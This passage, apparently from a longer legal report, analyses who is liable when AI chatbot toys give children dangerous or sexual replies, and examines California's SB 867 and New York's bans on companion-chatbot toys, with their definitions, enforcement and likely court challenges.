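If the family can prove what the bear said, the brand may blame the child for prompting it. Scenarica's *The Warning Label* reports that OpenAI made a similar argument in the Raine wrongful-death case in November 2025, attributing the harm to misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms. The argument is weak for a toy because the directive's recitals treat the foreseeable behaviour of children as part of a product's foreseeable use, and US courts also generally expect manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse. Small children ask about fire, repeat rude words and ask the same question ten times. A teenage brother who spends an evening tricking the bear into swearing is a harder case, but older siblings are common, so the brand should expect some of this too.

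A brand can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular reply. Nobody can test every possible input. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* puts the number of possible full-length inputs to one version of GPT-4 at about 10^640,000. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that this kind of unpredictability strains the rule that a company is liable in negligence only for foreseeable harm. Some scholars answer that a company only has to foresee the general type of failure. *Acting with AI* accepts that this test can establish a duty of care, but not that it can determine how to divide the blame among several parties.

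The general approach is more convincing for the bear. A toy brand does not need to predict the sentence in which its bear will mention matches, just as a dog's owner does not need to predict which visitor it will bite. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* likewise argues that a new or obscure chain of causes should not excuse an AI developer. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) similarly treats invented legal citations as a foreseeable engineering risk, because they can be calculated from a model's architecture and input. Dividing the blame between the brand and the model provider remains difficult, but the child usually does not have to resolve that question.

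In the EU, a brand might turn to the state-of-the-art defence, which covers undiscoverable defects. Courts in the blood cases disagreed on whether it covers a known risk that testing cannot detect in each unit. The Amsterdam court accepted the defence because no test could then have found the virus in that donation. The English judge rejected it because the supplier already knew that some blood carried hepatitis C. The English approach fits the bear better, because its brand knows that language models sometimes give dangerous answers, even if it does not know which reply will be the next one.

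Member states can also remove the defence. Those that want to keep existing exceptions must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can introduce a new exception only for specific categories of products, and only if it is proportionate and in the public interest. The state must then normally wait up to six months while the Commission considers the proposal. A government worried about AI toys could use this procedure to remove the defence for those toys alone.

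California bars one version of the unpredictability argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). That wording covers both the model provider and the toy brand.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. In its example of a failed attempt, Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

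Business groups feared that California's AB 316 would stop companies from presenting any evidence about how their AI behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence would remain available (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). Under the final text, defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

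AB 316 will therefore change little in the case of the bear. The brand cannot argue to a California jury that the bear acted autonomously, but it can make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen the reply. It can also blame the model provider or the parents. The family still has to prove its whole case. The law is most useful for blocking the autonomy defence, which might have become more tempting as AI systems act with less supervision.

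### Who should pay for harm that care cannot prevent

Scholars disagree about whether defect law is appropriate. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the legal scholar Anat Lior describes three camps, one favouring product liability, another negligence and the third strict liability.

Supporters of product liability argue that courts have faced opaque technology before. According to Lawfare, strict product liability arose when mass production replaced handicrafts and buyers could no longer understand how companies made their goods. A language model is harder to inspect than a bottling plant, but the injured person is in a similar position. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, call the difficulties of looking inside AI only "seemingly insurmountable". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies existing law even to false statements about people, imposing liability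 if a defective design produced them. The bear largely supports their argument, since a court can decide whether the bear needed a filter without understanding how the model works.

The case for negligence is that it judges what a company did instead of searching for a flaw in software that always has some chance of failing. A court could ask how the brand tested the bear, whether it monitored conversations and how quickly it responded to complaints. Alilo, whose bunny failed PIRG's tests again a year after a warning, would have trouble under this standard. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence as the main basis for liability but proposes strengthening it by borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability and extending the duty of care to emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. A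 bear that starts a sexual conversation with a child would be a strong candidate for this extended duty. The paper also argues that tort law alone is inadequate for the most advanced AI, and calls for regulation before release.

These two camps are closer than their names suggest. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the Third Restatement already made liability for design defects more like negligence. A brand that omitted a cheap filter would be liable under either approach, and one that had taken every reasonable precaution might escape liability under both.

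Under strict liability, even a careful brand would pay. In the fleet example, the filter leaves 73 harmful replies a year, which would cause about three burns every four years. Under negligence or the risk-utility test, the burned children might receive nothing. If each burn cost $20,000, strict liability would make the brand pay an average of $14,600 a year, or 29 cents per bear. Without the filter, burns would cost the brand $146,000 a year, so it would buy the filter without a court telling it to. The price of the bear would then include the harm it causes, which seems fairer than leaving the whole cost with an unlucky child.

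Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, favours strict liability under certain conditions and sketches a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Claimants would apply to an agency for scheduled benefits and could not sue under state law for the harms the scheme covered. He reaches a different conclusion for financial and legal AI, where existing duties of care and loyalty can address much of the problem.

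Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that many people already have insurance for their injuries. If companies must insure against the same injuries, customers pay for cover twice, and the extra cost could exceed the benefit of greater safety. The objection looks weak at 29 cents per bear, although that figure leaves out legal costs and claims for distress. It is stronger for AI services that millions of people use in situations where accidents are common anyway.

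Strict liability for outputs also needs a definition of a harmful output. Directions that suit an adult can endanger a five-year-old, so a court would have to decide what the bear should have said to this child. That is very close to deciding whether the bear was defective. Whatever the standard of liability, the family would still have to prove that the bear gave the answer and that the child followed it.

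The American Law Institute is drafting principles on civil liability for AI, led by its reporters, Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan. When the project began in 2024, Geistfeld said that there were too few cases to restate, according to the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Its advisers were still discussing a draft in June 2026. The project covers bodily injury and property damage, so it could help a court decide who pays for a burned hand, but not whether to compensate a frightened child.

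## Laws that ban or specially regulate chatbot toys

Under general product law, somebody has to show that a particular toy is dangerous or defective. In 2026, lawmakers in California and New York avoided this requirement by banning a category of AI toys for several years. Both laws define the category by whether a toy can act as a friend, and neither mentions dangerous advice. The bans therefore cover a harmless but affectionate toy bear, but could allow the sale of one that tells children how to light a match, especially in New York.

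### California's SB 867

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867 on 10 September 2026, along with other bills on children's internet use that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The bill had passed the state Senate unanimously and the Assembly 74 to 1 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*).

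The final text of California's SB 867, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), prohibits anyone from making, selling or exchanging a toy that "includes a companion chatbot", holding one for sale, or offering one to a retailer. The ban should start on 1 January 2027, the normal date for California laws passed the year before, and it expires on 1 January 2031.

The ban defines a toy as any physical item that a company designs, markets or makes for under-16s to play with. An earlier version covered products for under-18s, but only if the manufacturer designed or intended them for that age group. The new wording better handles listings like those on Amazon that promoted toys to three-year-olds but gave an age of 16 to 18, because marketing alone now brings a toy within the ban. The ban doesn't cover apps, since they aren't physical items, so a child could still talk to the bear's character on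 a tablet.

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs. A video game character is exempt if it talks only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex. A smart speaker is exempt only if it is a stand-alone device that does not sustain a relationship with the user or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. A brand could not use this exemption for a toy bear with a smart speaker inside, because it sells the bear to stir a child's emotions.

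The definition comes from SB 243, a California law that has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. Those duties suit teenagers using phones better than young children playing with toys, and they do not cover directions for finding matches. For known minors, operators must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexual conduct, but Kumma's sexual conversations might not have broken that rule.

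### New York's five-year ban

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on 24 November. The law takes effect on 22 February 2027, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026), too late for the Christmas season. It lasts five years from that date, into February 2032. That is slightly longer than the "through 2031" that Hughes (2026) gives in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*.

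New York's law defines a chatbot toy as a children's toy with an "AI companion" embedded in it or integrated with it (New York State Senate, 2026). "Integrated" clearly covers a hosted model. The statute does not mention the internet, so a toy with a language model stored inside it could also be illegal. The governor's office described the law more narrowly, as covering toys that use an internet connection to hold conversations with children, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). The law borrows the federal definition of a children's toy, which covers products for children aged 12 or younger, so a robot for 14-year-olds would be illegal in California but not in New York.

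The signed text matches the last version from the New York State Assembly (2026), numbered A11144-B. The version the New York State Senate (2026) printed in March would have taken effect after 60 days instead of 90. It would also have required several state officials to report on the toys within four years, covering fifteen topics from educational value to data sales, and allowed the attorney general to sue anyone who broke the ban. Lawmakers later removed the reporting requirement and narrowed the power to sue.

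### Toys that forget

A brand might try to avoid the bans by making its toy bear delete everything when a conversation ends, but this is risky in California. The definition there describes a chatbot that can meet social needs, "including by" having human-like features and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The brand would argue that the ability to sustain a relationship is a requirement, which its bear does not meet. A family suing the brand would argue that this ability is an example of how a chatbot can meet social needs.

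The smart speaker exemption supports the family's reading. One of its conditions is that the speaker does not sustain a relationship. If every companion chatbot had to sustain one, that condition would be redundant, because a speaker that didn't would already fall outside the definition. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. SB 867 also does not define "interaction". If each question and answer counts as one, a bear that remembers for ten minutes can sustain a relationship across dozens of them.

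A toy that doesn't remember past sessions has a much better chance of avoiding the ban in New York. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a lasting human-like relationship by retaining information about earlier interactions or sessions and the user's preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The word "and" joins the items, so a system that lacks any one of them appears to fall outside the ban. The brand could also keep the bear's memory and instruct the model never to ask how the child feels.

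The model would sometimes fail to follow the brand's written instructions. If the bear asked about feelings in one conversation out of 1,000, the brand would argue that it had not designed the bear to do so, and would offer those instructions as proof. In a lawsuit over a burned hand, the same brand would instead want the design to mean whatever the software actually does, and the instructions to count only as a goal.

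Removing the memory might make the bear somewhat safer, but the Miko 3, which has no such memory, still told PIRG's testers where to look for matches. The attorney general would also have trouble checking compliance, since a brand can turn the memory off before a test and back on afterward.

### Who can be sued

California's ban applies to the factory, importer, brand and shop. Read literally, it also applies to a parent who sells a used chatbot bear at a garage sale. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026) records that the California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they "knowingly" sold an illegal toy, but lawmakers did not add that word.

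SB 867 probably doesn't cover the model provider, because it prohibits making a toy and the provider makes a language model. SB 867 also has no equivalent of the words "component part", which make the provider's status arguable under federal safety law. A provider that sold its own toy would be bound like any other seller. The provider could not safely argue that a hosted model isn't "included" in a toy, because most AI toys use hosted models and the ban would then cover few of them.

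California relies mainly on private lawsuits, using the remedies in SB 243. Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can seek a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A parent could argue that paying $99 for an illegal toy is an injury. If a court agreed and treated each sale as a violation, a claim by 5,000 buyers would be worth $5 million, about ten times what they paid. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 867* (2026) records a warning that such cases could put "potentially significant" cost pressure on the courts.

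The law would also help a child who was burned after the bear explained how to use matches. She would have to prove only that the sale was illegal and caused her injury, not that the bear was defective. She would still need evidence of what the bear said.

Only the attorney general can use the enforcement clause in New York's ban. The state can seek an order to stop the sales, plus up to $15,000 a day for each violation, without proving that anyone was hurt. Selling one kind of toy bear for 30 days could cost a brand $450,000, or more if a court counted each bear as a separate violation.

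The penalty clause applies only to an "operator", meaning a company that "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy". The brand is an operator because it runs the server and sells the bear. A toy shop that sells the bear breaks the ban, but it is probably not an operator, because it does not operate a chatbot and the statute lists operators and sellers separately. The model provider may well "provide" the AI companion, but it does not make, distribute or sell the toy, which are the acts the law prohibits. Hughes reports that the law applies to online and physical retailers, which is true of the ban but doubtful for the penalties. Relying on this gap would be risky for shops, because another New York statute lets the attorney general sue businesses that repeatedly break the law.

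### The case for a pause

Supporters mainly argue that companies are selling these toys before there is enough evidence about their effects on children. Padilla, who wrote SB 867, wants to give lawmakers time to update safety rules. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored his bill, argues that companion chatbots use memory and persuasion to build relationships with children who cannot yet tell artificial relationships from human ones. The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch adds that young children may become emotionally dependent on a machine that imitates empathy.

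The research they cite is relevant but indirect. Children Now relies partly on studies of how children treat voice assistants, which covered the relevant age group but older technology. The pediatricians cite a commentary about adolescents, a third of whom reported using AI companions for social interaction. Neither source shows how prolonged use of a chatbot toy affects young children. The published toy tests support a pause more directly, at least for the risk of dangerous or sexual replies.

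Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, objects that a sales ban will leave researchers knowing as little in 2031 as they do now. He prefers public scrutiny, which led Kumma's maker to withdraw and audit the bear but did not fix Alilo's bunny, which failed PIRG's tests two years in a row. His point about research is stronger, particularly in New York. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the ban's sponsor, said the pause gives the state time to study the toys' effects, but the signed law no longer requires a study. In California, researchers could still give toys to families for a study as long as they didn't sell them, but New York's ban also covers distribution and has no exception for research.

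Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the ban discourages investment in safer toys because it applies whatever safety measures a manufacturer takes. This is a fair criticism, since the ban treats a brand that spent heavily on filters the same as one that spent nothing. Supporters could answer that brands now have until 2031 to develop toys that lawmakers would accept, though a company with no sales in the two states has less money to do so.

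The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against what it regards as excessive litigation, complained that the definition of a toy was too broad and would invite lawsuits. Lawmakers later limited the definition to physical products for children under 16, which answers part of the complaint, but they kept the vaguer phrase "capable of meeting a user's social needs".

The toy industry opposes moratoriums and supports further study, according to The Dispute Index. In March, The Toy Association said in *AI in Toys* (2026) that it was writing "rigorous, voluntary" guidelines with its members. Such guidelines could raise standards among large companies that want to protect their reputations, but they would have little effect on marketplace sellers that have never joined the association.

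### Other ways to write the law

Lawmakers elsewhere have proposed less drastic laws. A Maryland bill would have required an assessment before sale, which would have allowed well-made toys to stay on the market. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that the bill failed. Such assessments work only if the tests are long enough to detect rare failures.

In Congress, H.R. 8382 would ban chatbot toys nationally, enforced through the Consumer Product Safety Act. This would settle the argument over the CPSC's refusal to police speech, because Congress itself would have made the toys unlawful. The agency could also work with customs officers to stop shipments at the border, which a state attorney general cannot do. S. 5171 would instead order a study and an action plan. Of these proposals, it is the closest to what the toy industry wants. It would supply the research that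 New York dropped, but it would not remove any toys from sale in the meantime.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer, the company that puts the system to use, would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would weaken the argument that a chatbot's output is an idea and not a product. The toy brand and the model provider could still dispute who is liable, because a brand that adds its own instructions, memory and filter to a rented model might be a deployer, a deployer that has modified the system, or the developer of a new one.

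| Measure | Approach | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 867 | Ban for toys for under-16s; private lawsuits | Signed; applies from January 2027 |
| New York S.9408A | Ban for toys for children up to 12; attorney general enforces | Signed; applies from 22 February 2027 |
| Maryland bill | Assessment before sale | Failed |
| H.R. 8382 | National ban under the CPSA | Introduced, not passed |
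| S. 5171 | Federal study and action plan | Introduced, not passed |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal liability for developers and deployers | Introduced, not passed |

The three federal bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

Some states regulate what companion chatbots do on any device. The Toy Association reported in March that legislators in Oregon and Washington had passed bills restricting features that encourage emotional dependence. A similar New York law, signed in October, requires companies to block "harmful features" for users under 18, including pretending to be a friend, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). The New York law could cover the robot for 14-year-olds that the toy ban doesn't reach. These laws are better suited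 to toys that encourage emotional dependence, such as the bear that begs a child to stay, than to toys that give dangerous information, such as the bear that explains matches.

### Possible challenges in court

A toy company could argue that federal law overrides the bans. Under the CPSA, once a federal safety standard covers a particular risk of injury, a state generally cannot impose different requirements for the same risk. The argument looks weak now because the federal toy standard does not limit what a toy says. It would be stronger if the standard's committee added a rule against dangerous instructions, because the industry could then argue that states may not impose a different one. The states could still answer that their bans also address emotional dependence, which is a different risk.

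The White House has pressed for fewer state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. But an executive order cannot cancel a state statute, and this one told officials to leave child-safety laws out of the federal override they were drafting. The framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 recommends strengthening protections for minors and avoiding what the Toy Association's summary calls "a fragmented, state-by-state" system. The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

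A free speech challenge is more dangerous for the states. The company would first have to persuade a court that a language model's replies are speech, which remains unsettled. If they are, New York's definition is a problem for the state because it singles out toys that talk about feelings and personal matters. A court that considered this a restriction on content would normally require the state to show a compelling need and use the least restrictive means that works. Protecting small children is a compelling aim, but the company could propose milder measures, such as compulsory filters or parental controls.

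The supporters' main argument, that a ban gains time for research, would also be awkward in court. A legislature that makes it comes close to admitting that it lacks proof of harm, and inconclusive evidence was one reason California lost the violent video games case in 2011. The states would do better to rely on the transcripts of advice about matches and knives, although the bans' definitions do not mention such advice. They could also argue that they are regulating how a product works, and that parents can still tell their children any story. A court that accepted this would apply a more lenient test, which the bans might well pass.

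The Constitution also limits state laws that burden interstate commerce, but a challenge on that ground would probably fail. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Like that law, the toy bans treat local and outside companies the same. New York's ban applies only to acts "in this state", but California's SB 867 lacks that phrase. Read literally, it would prohibit an Ohio factory from making chatbot toys for sale in Texas. California courts presume that the state's statutes apply only within its borders, and they would almost certainly read SB 867 that way.

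### Bears already sold, and ovens

The bans give regulators and families a much simpler case than general product law does, because nobody has to measure a failure rate or decide whether a reply was a defect. But the bans cover only new sales. A family that receives a bear this Christmas can keep it, and the brand can continue running its server, or switch the bear to a worse model, until well after 2031. In California, SB 243's duties would still apply to those conversations, but they do not cover advice about matches.

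A brand might also sell an ordinary bear with a microphone and wifi in 2027, then add the chatbot through an update, so that the bear contained no chatbot when the shop sold it. Neither text expressly deals with this, but a court could treat the update as part of the sale if it decided that the brand had planned both. A shop with unsold chatbot bears could lawfully sell them if the brand permanently disabled the chatbot.

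Neither ban covers the voice-controlled oven, because it is not a toy. California's ban, which takes effect in January, will prohibit a play oven that befriends a child but will not apply to a real oven whose language model can turn on the heat when the kitchen is empty. SB 243 might apply to an oven that remembered its owner's troubles and chatted about them, but its duties would concern suicide and sexual content, not fire. The AI LEAD Act is the only measure in the table written broadly enough to help someone whose oven burned down the kitchen, though it would not help until after the fire.
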